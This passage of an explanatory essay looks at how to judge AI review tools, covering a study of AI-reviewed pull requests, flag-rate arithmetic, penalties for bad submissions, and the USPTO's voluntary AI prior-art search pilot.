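The two groups of pull requests probably also differed before review. A maintainer who comments on a pull request is already interested in it to some extent, but nobody may have cared about many of those in the other group. When the researchers collected the data, 20% of the pull requests that only an AI tool reviewed were still open, compared with 10% of those that people reviewed. The AI tools in the sample never approved or rejected anything, so people made the decisions in both groups. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that their correlation doesn't establish a cause.

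They also examined the 98 pull requests that only AI tools had reviewed and that projects had closed without merging. They counted the comments containing words associated with serious problems, such as crashes and security holes. In 59 of the 98, no more than 30% of the comments contained such words, and the researchers conclude that noise from the other comments contributed to the rejections. But they didn't make the same count for merged pull requests or for human reviewers, whose comments might have scored no better. A keyword count can also miss important comments, such as "This treats a loss as a profit."

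A proper test needs submissions whose faults the researchers already know. The court experiments met that condition because Liu and colleagues put the wrong citations into the briefs themselves. For code, researchers could plant faults in working programs, or follow merged changes for a year and count how many needed repair.

Even a mediocre AI reviewer could be useful if people examined what it flagged. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submissions are bad, and the reviewer flags 60% of those along with 10% of the good ones. It will flag 125 submissions, of which 95 are good. A person has to read 125 submissions instead of 1,000 and can find 30 of the 50 bad ones. The other 20 get through, and the people who sent the 95 good ones wait longer for an answer.

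A 60% chance of being caught would also allow a much smaller penalty to deter bad submissions. By the formula for audits, $467 would be enough to make the $120 submission unprofitable, compared with $10,000 when an institution audits 8%. But if a submitter can make small changes and resubmit without a penalty, and the software judges each version independently, a bad submission has a 78% chance of passing within three attempts. Someone with access to the same software can make those attempts privately and submit only the version that passes.

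The USPTO's automated search pilot, which opened in October 2025, uses AI more narrowly. An applicant could pay $450, or less for small businesses and individuals, to have an AI tool look for earlier inventions before an examiner started work. The applicant receives a list of up to ten documents and can narrow the application, abandon it or do nothing. The examiner still decides whether to grant the patent.

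Because the pilot is voluntary, it may miss the applications that most need a search. An applicant who suspects their invention is not new has little reason to pay for a list of documents that could prove it. The applicants who joined may also differ from the rest, so comparing how many patents each group obtains would not show how well the tool works. The office could instead check how often the AI's list contains the documents that examiners later rely on to reject an application.

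An office that doesn't examine patents could run the same kind of search on all of them and publish the results in the register. A small manufacturer who received a demand for royalties would have ten documents to start from, and might not need to find the old catalogue on its own.
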